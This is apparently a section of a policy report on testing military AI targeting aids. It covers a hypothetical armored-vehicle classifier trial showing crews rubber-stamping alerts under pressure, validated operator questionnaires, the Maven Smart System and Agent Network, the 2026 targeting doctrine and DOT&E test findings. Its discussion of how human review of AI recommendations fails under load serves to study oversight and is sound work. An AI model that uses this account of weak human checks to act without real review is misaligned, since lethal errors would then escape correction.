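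Writing out the table exposes a possible problem before anyone runs a trial. The gunner has to examine boxed vehicles and search for unboxed ones at the same time. When alerts arrive quickly, the search is the easier task to drop, because the screen shows no prompt for it.

The strategy therefore commits testers to four measures of behavior, which they must report separately for each condition:

- The share of false alerts that crews reject.
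- The share of real alerts that crews approve.
- The share of missed hostile vehicles that crews find for themselves.
- The share of all approved targets that really are hostile.

The software logs every alert and decision, the time between them, and whether the gunner used the sight before deciding. Testers combine these logs with questionnaires and short interviews, as CDAO recommends.

Two days of free play follow the scripted runs, with a third day in reserve. The opposing team may notice that cheap decoys set off alerts and park a dozen of them along a road to create a surge of alerts. If the trick works once, testers use the reserve day to repeat it with other crews.

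The last part of the draft covers the years after fielding. The DoD manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria that will trigger further operational tests. Test organizations must also make it possible to promptly detect data drift, which occurs when the data reaching a model change from those that developers and testers used. They must support safeguards such as automatic alerts and the ability to restore an earlier version of the software. A program could meet all these requirements by monitoring only the classifier and its surroundings, so the draft also calls for measuring how often crews reject an alert.

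That measure is useful because the vehicle can record it without anyone knowing what each target really was. A sudden fall in rejections might mean that the classifier has improved, or that crews have stopped checking it. The logs don't show which, so someone should then compare a sample of approvals with the recorded video.

### The results of the trial

In each condition, the ten crews together face 400 vehicles, 100 of them hostile. The classifier flags 90 hostile vehicles and 30 harmless ones, so its recall is 90 percent (90/100) and its precision is 75 percent (90/120). Crews never approve a harmless vehicle that the classifier did not flag.

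| Result | Routine | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's recall | 90% | 90% |
| Classifier's precision | 75% | 75% |
| Real alerts approved | 86 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| False alerts approved | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| False alerts rejected | 60% | 10% |
| Missed hostile vehicles found by crews | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Right approvals in total | 90 | 88 |
| Wrong approvals in total | 12 | 27 |
| Share of approvals that are right | 88% | 77% |

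The last row divides right approvals by all approvals:

- Routine: (86 + 4) / (86 + 4 + 12) = 90/102 = 88 percent.
- Surge: 88 / (88 + 27) = 88/115 = 77 percent.

If the crew approved every alert automatically, 75 percent of approvals would be right, which is the classifier's precision. In the surge, the three soldiers improve on that by less than two percentage points, because they stop three wrong approvals but lose two right ones. In routine conditions, they stop 18 wrong approvals and lose four right ones, but make up for those by finding four hostile vehicles that the classifier missed.

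Wrong approvals more than double in the surge, which increases the harm to everyone other than the enemy. The number of hostile vehicles approved falls only from 90 to 88, so a commander interested mainly in destroying the enemy might still regard the surge as a success.

Crews under pressure may have become more willing to approve targets, or they may have become worse at telling real alerts from false ones. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such choices, can help separate the two. Suppose the crews had kept their routine ability to tell alerts apart and had only become willing enough to approve 88 of the 90 real ones. In the theory's simplest model, they would have approved about 16 false alerts, not 27. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that crews could not examine the targets properly. Slowing the stream of alerts would probably help more than ordering crews to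 be careful.

Thirty false alerts is a small sample. If each alert were an independent trial, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rejection rate would be about 42 to 75 percent in routine conditions and about 4 to 26 percent in the surge, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But only ten crews made these decisions, and four of them could account for all 12 wrong approvals in routine conditions if they accepted every false alert they saw. Testers should report results for each crew, because four badly trained crews and ten slightly careless ones need different remedies.

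### Which clauses would expose the difference

A tester looking for this problem can find support in several binding clauses, although most leave room for a narrower reading.

| What the guidance calls for | Source | Binding? | Result in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model metrics | AI manual | Yes | No difference between the conditions |
| How much work the system can handle | AI manual | Yes | No difference if testers count only the vehicles that the software processes |
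| How often the system performs its tasks correctly | AI manual | Yes | 88% and 77%, if "system" includes the crew |
| Users' ability to recognize and react to unexpected behavior | AI manual | Yes | 60% and 10% of false alerts rejected, if a false alert counts as unexpected |
| Evidence of performance across the full operational space | AI manual | Yes | Separate surge results, if the program includes surges in that space |
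| User workload | Manual 5000.100 | Yes | Higher workload in the surge, but not the number of wrong approvals |
| Users' understanding during workload spikes, and trust compared with performance across conditions | CDAO's framework | No | The fall in crews' ability to reject false alerts |

The requirement on operational space is probably the most useful of the binding ones. The DoD manual directs testers to define that space, collect evidence and explain how the system performs across all of it. If the Army expects crews to fight under artillery fire with many vehicles in view, the testers can hardly leave those conditions out. But because the testers help define the space, they could describe it by terrain, weather and light without mentioning the crew's workload.

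Directive 3000.09 supports the same inquiry less directly, through its aim of reducing "unintended engagements". The Department of Defense's glossary defines these as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". Whether a shot at a mislabeled farm truck qualifies is open to argument. The vehicle's commander intended to hit the truck, having approved it in the belief that it was hostile, but the senior commander who ordered attacks only on enemy vehicles did not. Counting the shot as unintended fits the directive's purpose better, because otherwise crews could approve any number of harmless vehicles without causing an unintended engagement.

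A report on the classifier alone is the most likely to omit the difference. It would give the same figures for both conditions, all of them true: recall of 90 percent, precision of 75 percent and accuracy of 90 percent (360 of 400 vehicles labeled correctly). The test strategy must also include a "model card", a short document on the model's capabilities, limitations and performance, and a program could copy the same three numbers into it.

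Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that this is a general weakness, and that testing has concentrated on the equipment's performance and reliability while neglecting its integration with operators. The foreword to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook gives developmental testers a practical reason to correct this. It describes early tests of HSI and calibrated trust as critical to avoiding costly rework.

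An operational report could also miss the problem despite using real crews. If testers combined the two conditions, they would report 178 correct approvals out of 217, or 82 percent. Readers would not learn that crews were checking the alerts in one condition and mostly not checking them in the other. The percentage would also depend on how much of the trial the testers devoted to surges.

### The questionnaires DOT&E recommends

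DOT&E recommends a repository of validated scales, which are questionnaires that researchers have checked statistically. Four of them cover usability, workload, trust in automation and training, all of which matter for the armored vehicle.

#### Usability and workload

The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex" (HRI Scale Database, *System Usability Scale (SUS)*, 2025). Users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The statements alternate between favorable and unfavorable, so testers subtract 1 from the rating of each favorable statement and subtract the rating of each unfavorable one from 5. They add the results and multiply by 2.5. The score ranges from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage of tasks completed. A gunner who answers 5 to every favorable statement and 2 to every unfavorable one scores 87.5.

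John Brooke developed the scale at Digital Equipment Corporation and released it in 1986. *SUS: A Retrospective* (Brooke, 2013) describes it as a quick measure of how usable people find a system. A high score could even hide the problem with the armored vehicle. A large button that approves a target with one touch may be pleasant to use, but it also makes it easy to approve the wrong vehicle in a hurry.

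The NASA Task Load Index measures how demanding a task felt. Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, a low score means users think they did well. The unweighted score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted version, users also go through all 15 pairs of these factors and choose the one in each that contributed more to their workload. A factor's weight is the number of times they chose it.

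The two versions can produce quite different scores from the same ratings. Suppose a gunner gives these answers after the surge:

| Subject | Rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 95 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 |
| Effort | 80 | 3 |
| Own performance | 25 | 2 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 |

The unweighted score is 360/6 = 60. The weighted score is 1,145/15, or about 76. The test strategy should specify which version testers will use, especially because there is no agreed score above which workload is too high.

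This questionnaire would probably detect that the surge was harder, which makes it the most useful of the four for finding conditions that need a closer look. It would not show how the extra work affected the crew's decisions. One crew might feel overwhelmed and still reject most false alerts, while another might feel fairly relaxed because it had stopped checking them. The gunner in the table rated his own performance as good, but he may have had no way of knowing whether it was.

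#### Trust and training

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine statements. Four concern the user's understanding of the system, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern its performance, such as "The system performs consistently". Users rate each statement from 1 to 7, and higher average scores mean more trust. Testers can report scores for the two groups of statements separately, which helps distinguish a crew that only finds the classifier useful from one that also knows where it fails.

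In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) tested whether TOAST scores match what people do. They did the study for DOT&E at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization. They analyzed data from 294 people, recruited online, who sorted boxes of bullets and empty casings with a simulated assistant called Helper. Helper was right 90 percent of the time for about half the participants and 60 percent of the time for the rest.

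Participants first decided box by box whether to accept Helper's answer or sort the box themselves. They then made the same choice for groups of four boxes, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for mistakes. Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how participants' manual sorting changed as the penalty rose. They found practically no correlation between that measure and participants' final TOAST scores (*r* = −0.03).

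The scale did detect a bad assistant. After the first set of decisions, trust fell significantly among people who had used the 60 percent version but did not change significantly among those who had used the 90 percent version. After the second set, it fell in both groups, although Helper was as accurate as before. Porter and Fealing suggest that some of the fall may have occurred because participants could not change their minds within a group of four.

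The missing correlation may not mean that trust and reliance are unrelated. Most participants earned between one and two dollars, and they lost only points when they made a mistake. The penalties appeared in random order, which Porter and Fealing think may have obscured a connection between trust and reliance. Another 120 people dropped out, and they may have differed from those who stayed. Soldiers in a realistic trial might act more consistently with their questionnaire answers. But a program that wanted to use a TOAST score in place of observed reliance would need evidence that the two are correlated, which this study does not provide.

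A trust questionnaire is still useful because it can help explain why crews relied on the classifier. During the surge, crews may have approved alerts because they had no time to check them. If so, training them to distrust the classifier would do little good. Low trust scores alongside a high approval rate would suggest that lack of time was the reason, and interviews could test this.

The Operational Assessment of Training Scale (OATS) is a survey of users about their training. Lillard, Vickers and colleagues (*Measuring Training Efficacy*, 2022) developed it with the Army's test organization and confirmed that its items fall into two groups, one on whether the training was relevant to real operations and the other on how well it prepared users to operate the system. Testers should score the two groups separately, because a course can cover the right subjects and still leave users unprepared.

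For the armored vehicle, the timing of the OATS matters as much as its wording. Crews who complete it at the end of their course have not yet faced a surge, and may sincerely report that the course prepared them well. Testers could give it again after the trial, once crews have seen which of their approvals were wrong. Comparing the two sets of answers might help instructors improve the course, though the second set would also reflect the crews' disappointment with their results.

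All four questionnaires would miss most wrong approvals in this trial, because a crew that approves a false alert usually believes the target is hostile and so cannot report the mistake. Crews could give high scores for usability, trust and training and still have made 27 wrong approvals. To find those, testers have to compare each decision with what the vehicle really was.

### Whether 77 percent is acceptable

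The Army cannot decide from this figure alone whether to field the vehicle, so the strategy includes runs with the classifier switched off. If only 60 percent of crews' approvals were correct without the classifier in the same surge, the classifier would be an improvement, and withholding it could put more civilians at risk. If 85 percent were correct, the classifier would be making crews' decisions worse.

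The figure also depends on how many hostile vehicles are present. Suppose only 40 of the 400 vehicles were hostile, and the classifier and crews kept the same error rates as in the surge. The classifier would flag 36 hostile vehicles and 36 others. Crews would approve about 35 of the hostile vehicles and 32 of the others, so only 52 percent of approvals would be right. A pass mark of 77 percent means little unless the program also specifies what share of the vehicles are hostile.

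Someone also has to decide how many more missed targets to accept in order to reduce wrong approvals. Engineers could make the classifier more cautious, so that it flagged 80 of the 100 hostile vehicles and only ten of the 300 others. If crews approved alerts at the same rates as before, they would make about 78 right approvals and nine wrong ones, so 90 percent would be right. That is 18 fewer wrong approvals, but crews would leave 22 hostile vehicles alone instead of 12, and some of those might fire on friendly troops.

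Several officials share that responsibility. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses military requirements, including the "key performance parameters" that a weapon must meet. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees minimum thresholds for autonomy, but these would not settle the matter because the classifier performs identically in both conditions. DOT&E oversees the development of standards for realistic operational tests. It also evaluates whether weapons under its oversight have met testing standards that give enough confidence that failures have been minimized.

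The directive refers to "acceptable levels" without saying who decides what is acceptable. The program could set a maximum rate of wrong approvals in its requirements or its decision key before the trial. DOT&E could press for one if the vehicle is on the oversight list. Otherwise, the milestone decision authority would approve the test strategy without a figure and decide after the trial whether the result of 77 percent was good enough to proceed.

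## Maven Smart System: a targeting aid at the edge of the rules

Maven Smart System, developed by the American data-analysis company Palantir, is software that puts intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and helps military staff plan strikes against them. Maven does not fire weapons, but its users help to choose what other units attack, so their mistakes can be as deadly as a gunner's. The department's rule on human judgment in the use of force, in Directive 3000.09, covers only weapon systems.

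### What Maven does and who uses it

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts at the time spent 16-hour days watching for small anomalies. Detection software helped, but they still had to work across eight screens. Maven's engineers joined military units, studied how people made decisions and built the platform around that. This use of HSI in design may explain Maven's popularity. Stanley gave no trial results showing how well people perform with the system.

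Maven now takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, according to *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Every combatant command was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. In October, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all of its commands, including the reserves. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, adds that about 5,500 Marines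 had used it in a single month that summer, when the license covered only certain commands.

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the platform a program of record, with its own line in the defense budget, by September 30. His memo moves its management from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery, to a program office in CDAO. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Feinberg as saying the change will "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", but does not identify those standards. Terrill's October article does not mention whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

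The new status could matter a good deal for operators. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that Maven had no formalized training because it was not a program of record, and that the services organize training only once a system becomes one. Commands were already using Maven in combat when the article appeared. The Marine Corps now offers training materials on a secure website.

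### From a detection to a decision to strike

Stanley demonstrated Maven in public in March 2026. Using that demonstration and the descriptions in DefenseScoop and Tom's Hardware, we can follow one target through the system, such as a truck that a drone has filmed beside a road.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Computer vision draws a yellow box around the truck; blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones | Look at the truck and at other data on the map |
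| Nominate | Moves the detection into a targeting workflow | Enter the truck as a detection with a few clicks |
| Match | Recommends an aircraft or other platform, and a munition | Compare the options |
| Choose | Presents courses of action | Select one |
| Act | Carries the selected plan forward in the same system | Decide whether to strike |

AI's role is clearest in detecting the truck and recommending a weapon. DefenseScoop's account leaves out who confirms that the truck is hostile, who checks for civilians nearby and who has the authority to approve the strike. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the demonstration did not cover everything Maven does, and that viewers were wrong to conclude that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

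The software can influence the decision well before anyone makes it. People may never examine a truck if the software doesn't draw a box around it. By the time a commander sees a boxed truck, it already has a label, a place in a workflow and a proposed weapon.

An older case shows that correctly detecting a vehicle does not establish who is inside. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, takes this from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Two men died, and a survivor said that all three were farm workers going home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. In Shabibi's account, AI helped find the vehicle,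 but the account does not establish that the software labeled it hostile.

Stanley described Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from deployed operators to the President. Staff who no longer switch between eight screens have more attention for the target, but several people reviewing it on the same display may all make the same mistake. If three reviewers each miss 20 percent of wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all trust the same wrong label, the figure could be close to 20 percent. Maven lets users turn types of data on and off, which may help them check a label against its sources, but testers would have to establish whether users do this under pressure.

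### Which rules reach Maven

Maven is probably outside Directive 3000.09 because it is not itself a weapon. If a user sends a target from Maven to the crew of an armed drone, the directive covers the drone and its controls, but it is unclear whether it covers the screen where an analyst first accepted the target. An error made several steps before the strike could lead the crew to hit the wrong truck, even if their own interface is excellent.

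In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose moving that boundary. They note that the directive defines autonomy by the human's role in targeting, not by what a system is made of, so they would count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and direct weapons against them without further human intervention. The Pentagon says people still make those decisions in Maven, so the definition would cover a more independent successor rather than the present system. At one point they also include any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which, read broadly, could cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A narrower rule could require tests of the people who use targeting software without sending every such program to senior review.

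DOT&E's manual on AI fits Maven better because it is not limited to weapons. It mainly addresses supervised learning, the method used to train Maven's image software on millions of labeled pictures. The manual's requirement to evaluate the human-machine team should therefore apply to the yellow boxes and the people who act on them. Before 2026, a program could have argued that the manual did not clearly apply to a software service bought under a contract. The manual covers systems that DoD acquires through its formal acquisition system or through "non-standard" ones such as missile defense, and it does not specify whether such a service counts. The order to make Maven a program of record weakens that argument.

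| Part of Maven | Directive 3000.09 | DOT&E's AI manual | CDAO's HSI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detection | Probably not | Yes | Advice only |
| Weapon recommendations | Probably not | Depends on the type of AI, which the public descriptions do not specify | Advice only |
| Language model that answers users' questions | Probably not | No, because it is generative AI | Advice only |

The advice in the last column comes from CDAO, which now runs Maven, so CDAO's Maven office can decide whether to follow it. An outside check would be especially useful here.

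DOT&E would provide one if Maven were on its oversight list. Neither Stanley's testimony nor DefenseScoop's reporting on the memo shows whether it is. Maven looks like a strong candidate because its contract ceiling is nearly $1.3 billion and it plays a part in current combat operations.

### Speed, volume and correctness

Officials have published impressive numbers about Maven, mostly from Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran.

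| Claim | Who made or reported it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" | Stanley, in May | Speed |
| US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley, in September | Volume |
| Forces used Maven to identify and bomb over 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Defense officials, in Terrill | Volume |
| Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | NGA's director, in Tom's Hardware | Speed |
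| About 20 people matched the output of a 2,000-person cell | Reports about the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in Tom's Hardware | Output per person |

The volume figures are roughly consistent. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a separate CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks. But the figures count everything that US forces struck with Maven's help, however small. None of the claims includes the share of targets that people identified correctly or the number of bad recommendations they rejected. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance in the war.

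The comparison with the 2,000-person cell is the closest thing to a test of operators. It compares the corps with a unit from Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began in 2003, so two decades of other improvements in sensors and communications may explain some of the difference. Tom's Hardware doesn't report the trial design, number of teams or error rate. DefenseScoop mentions live-fire exercises with Maven but doesn't report results for operators either.

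If the 20 people in one claim had to review the 1,000 recommendations an hour in another and did nothing else, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time (20 × 3,600 / 1,000). That might be ample for a missile launcher in open desert but far too little for a house in a town, so a test needs to measure whether decisions are correct as well as how fast they are made. The two figures come from different settings, so they don't show how long anyone actually took.

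Stanley told Congress that AI can sift data faster and "often more accurately" than an analyst alone. He gave no figures, and his claim was about the software rather than the people using it. Airwars reports that civilian harm rose after the US began using Maven in operations, and its analysis of Somalia found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm. But the number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified, and the rise could have other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules.

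### Language models and the Agent Network

Users can also query Maven in ordinary language. As of April 2026, Anthropic's Claude provided this feature, but Newsmax reported that the arrangement was ending after Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for fully automated strikes or to track US citizens. Google, xAI and OpenAI were possible replacements. SOFX's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Eight Tech Giants for Classified Military Networks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements in May with eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, to put their AI on classified networks.

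Testers would need to evaluate the users again after the model is replaced, as they would after any update to a classifier. An analyst who has learned that one model tends to omit the date of an old report may not know that its replacement confuses two villages with similar names.

The department is giving people generative AI much faster than it is training them to use it. Stanley testified that GenAI.mil, the department's general platform for such tools, had over 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 people, about 2.5 percent of that number. The platform had also deployed over 60,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as running a search on a schedule.

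A project called Agent Network brought AI agents into targeting in June 2026. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds", according to the US Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The project builds on the Palantir technology behind Maven. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and states that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. In the announcement, it does not say who will do the testing or which rules will govern it. The agents probably use language models. If they do, DOT&E's manual on AI excludes them, and only the general measures of users that every test strategy needs would apply.

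Experts disagree about how reliable such agents are. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word or piece of a word, so it must sometimes invent answers when a task needs more. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication on agents, replied that they already compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. Sikka's argument is about theoretical limits and includes no error rate for reading intelligence reports, while Pashkov's experience is about speed. Neither shows how often a commander would receive a bad option or how often the commander would notice it.

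A defense intelligence official outside the project told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. That is a problem for any test of the operator, because testers need to know what the agents did before they can judge whether the commander relied on them sensibly.

Agents also make omissions harder to catch. A commander who sees three options can reject all of them, but cannot easily notice that the agents left out a fourth, such as waiting an hour until a market closes. Testers could build scenarios in which the agents' summary leaves out the best option or an important report, then record how often commanders ask for more before they decide.

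### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026, which sets out how the US armed forces decide what to attack, goes further than the department's assurances about Agent Network. In it, the Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. The doctrine isn't classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new text, and its report, as carried by NDTV, quotes a passage suggesting that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

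These passages come from a chapter on the future, so they don't establish that Maven works this way now. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, timing and effects of attacks. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-supported decisions but does not supply them.

Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent errors. Software might compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag a mismatch for a person to examine. This is a good use of AI because it gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the target. Its value would depend on how often the flags were right and whether reviewers still read them after many false alarms.

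Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens to strikes that nobody has time to examine. Suppose the software proposes 100 strikes, 90 right and ten wrong, and an officer has time to examine a random 60, judging each correctly. If every strike needs approval, 54 right ones go ahead and no wrong ones do. If strikes go ahead unless the officer stops them, all 90 right ones happen, along with four wrong ones that nobody examined. A commander under missile attack might accept four wrong strikes in return for 36 more right ones, but a commander striking targets in a city probably should not.

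The result is safer only if the officer refuses to approve proposals he has not examined. If he approves the remaining 40 without examining them to keep up with the queue, the same four wrong strikes occur, even though a human has formally approved every one.

### Testing whether the human decision is a real check

The Pentagon says it keeps a human in the loop for critical decisions. That assurance describes who has authority, and it could be true whether an officer studies every target or approves whatever the software recommends. A test is therefore needed to measure how much the person adds to the decision.

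One approach would be to vary the recommendation while keeping the evidence the same. Testers could prepare cases from old missions in which they know what each target really was. For each case, some officers would see a recommendation to strike, others would see the same images and reports with a recommendation not to strike, and a third group would see no recommendation. The pace should match real operations, and officers should not know which recommendations are wrong.

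Suppose the target in each of 20 cases is a civilian truck. These invented results would show a strong effect:

| Recommendation | Officers who approve the strike |
|---|---|
| Do not strike (correct) | 15% |
| None | 25% |
| Strike (wrong) | 65% |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the recommendation alone changes the approval rate by 50 percentage points. Officers still catch some of the software's errors, rejecting 35 percent of its wrong recommendations, but they do much worse than officers working without it.

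The results also imply that the software protects civilians in such cases only if it is right about more than four in five civilian trucks. If *q* is the share of civilian trucks that it wrongly recommends striking, officers approve 15 + 50*q* percent of these strikes. This is lower than the 25 percent approved by officers without a recommendation only if *q* is less than 0.2. Testers would also need a matching set of hostile targets, because officers could get a perfect score on the trucks by never approving a strike.

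Such a trial would also need to record which images and reports each officer opened, and whether officers felt free to refuse. An officer who rejects a target after finding a school on the map is a more dependable check than one who rejects every tenth target out of habit. CDAO may already be able to run the trial in Ender's Foundry, which Stanley described in his testimony as a simulation environment for improving human-machine teaming that uses data from live exercises. He did not mention plans to test Maven's users there.

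## What published tests show about practice

The Pentagon may have tested Maven's users without publishing the results, so Maven alone is weak evidence of whether other programs follow the guidance. DOT&E's annual reports to Congress cover more programs, because they summarize formal operational tests from every service. The services also publicize experiments with AI tools, but those experiments don't have to meet the same standards as formal operational tests.

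### Operators in DOT&E's annual figures

HSI problems are common in the systems that DOT&E tests. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists "deficient human systems integration" among the usual findings, along with immature software, poor reliability and insufficient training. In the year covered by the report, which ended on September 30, 2025, DOT&E evaluated 28 of the 173 systems on the oversight list. Its summary doesn't include the number that had HSI problems or the number that used AI.

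| Judgment | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 systems (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |

The samples are small, so the apparent sharp decline is uncertain. If two more systems had been effective, the share would have been 55 percent, slightly above the earlier average. The ten systems that were unsuitable or only partly suitable had problems with reliability, availability, safety and training.

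In 10 of the 28 evaluations, DOT&E did not have enough data for a full assessment because the tests took place early in the program or just before an early fielding. DOT&E also judged whether 26 tests were good enough to support conclusions, and rated 16 adequate, six partially adequate and four inadequate. These ratings were similar to those in earlier years.

DOT&E has some power to correct weak test plans before they cause such problems. In fiscal year 2025, it approved 28 test strategies and 87 test plans, and it rejected one of each because the programs had too few resources to check their simulations. It often attached conditions to its approvals, commonly about simulations, survivability, resources, untested capabilities and environments such as the Arctic. None of these common conditions was specifically about HSI.

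One explanation is that the strategies already had good measures of operators. Another is that DOT&E focused on other problems. CDAO's criticism that HSI is "often an afterthought" in test strategies makes the second more likely. CDAO has a framework to promote, and "often" is imprecise, but DOT&E keeps finding HSI problems in systems that reach operational testing, as one would expect if programs left HSI until late.

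DOT&E has made HSI one of its priorities for the coming year. It argues that the spread of AI and complex software makes it "more critical than ever" to learn how usable systems are and how much workload, fatigue and frustration they cause. It also says surveys "are often the only means to evaluate these issues". That is probably true of frustration but too pessimistic about workload, for which DOT&E's own manual on AI calls for cognitive and physiological assessments.

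### AI-related programs in the reports

DOT&E organizes its reports by service, not by whether a program uses AI, so choosing the relevant programs takes some judgment. The table covers three autonomous or highly automated systems that DOT&E has published articles on, and two prominent programs that had no article in its fiscal year 2025 report.

| Program | Latest article considered | Typical operators in an operational test | Measures of operators | Human-machine evaluation strategy |
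|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-Based Command and Control, air defense software with automated decision aids | 2024 | Not yet; test postponed | None described | Not mentioned |
| MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker aircraft for carriers | 2025 | Not yet; no operational test plan approved | None described | Not mentioned |
| Air-launched effects, Army drones that act as decoys or locate targets | 2024 | Not yet | No results | Too early to assess |
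| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Maven Smart System | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A program without an article may still be on the oversight list. The 2025 report has articles on about 90 programs, roughly half the number of systems on the list, and some of those programs were no longer on it.

#### Air defense software with decision aids

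Cloud-Based Command and Control comes closest of these programs to the teaming that the guidance describes. The Air Force developed it with Canada to give air defense staff in both countries a single picture of the sky and automated aids for deciding how to respond. It is part of a group of programs called the Advanced Battle Management System.

The Air Force has released new software versions every quarter since June 2023. According to DOT&E's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, operational testers observed every release and gave input on the developmental tests, the early involvement that the rules encourage. They planned their own assessment for the sixth release but postponed it because the software was too immature.

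DOT&E approved the test strategy in August 2024 on two conditions, one about checking simulations and one about cyber testing. The approved plan may still contain detailed measures of how staff use the decision aids. DOT&E expected to report the results in a classified document in fiscal year 2026.

#### A tanker tested with the wrong ground station

The Navy's MQ-25 shows that a flight test can produce a lot of data on an aircraft but very little on its operators. The Navy wanted to use flights between June 2019 and December 2021 for an early assessment that would support a production decision. Boeing owned, operated and paid for the prototype on those flights, and controlled it from a Boeing ground station. Navy pilots will use a different station, with consoles from Lockheed Martin.

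DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* calls the assessment inadequate for that decision. The reasons include the ground station and differences in the aircraft's structure, fuel system and communications. The ground station matters most to the operator because it contains the displays and controls. A pilot could handle an emergency well on Boeing's screens and still struggle to find the right control on Lockheed Martin's.

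The Navy received its first test aircraft of the newer design in May 2025. DOT&E approved an updated test strategy that November but had not yet approved any operational test plan. The office wants an assessment that includes flights from a carrier, where the aircraft will operate.

The Army's air-launched effects program was at an even earlier stage in fiscal year 2024. DOT&E could not make even a preliminary assessment because it was immature and had done no operational testing.

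### IVAS: soldiers compared with and without a headset

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a headset that put maps, thermal images and a rifle's sight picture in front of a soldier's eyes. Microsoft built it under a ten-year contract worth up to $22 billion. Testers measured how typical soldiers performed with the headset and with their existing equipment, which makes the trials a useful comparison for AI programs even though IVAS is not mainly an AI system.

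The main trial took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022, under a DOT&E-approved plan. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also used both sets of equipment on three live-fire ranges, by day and by night. They fired alone from a fixed position on one range, moved in pairs on another, and moved as a squad on the third.

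DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* for fiscal year 2022 reports that a company of soldiers was more successful on its missions with its old equipment than with IVAS. When soldiers fired in pairs on a range, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, nausea, dizziness or neck strain. They complained that they could not tell friend from foe, had trouble shooting and had too little peripheral vision, and they preferred their current night-vision devices.

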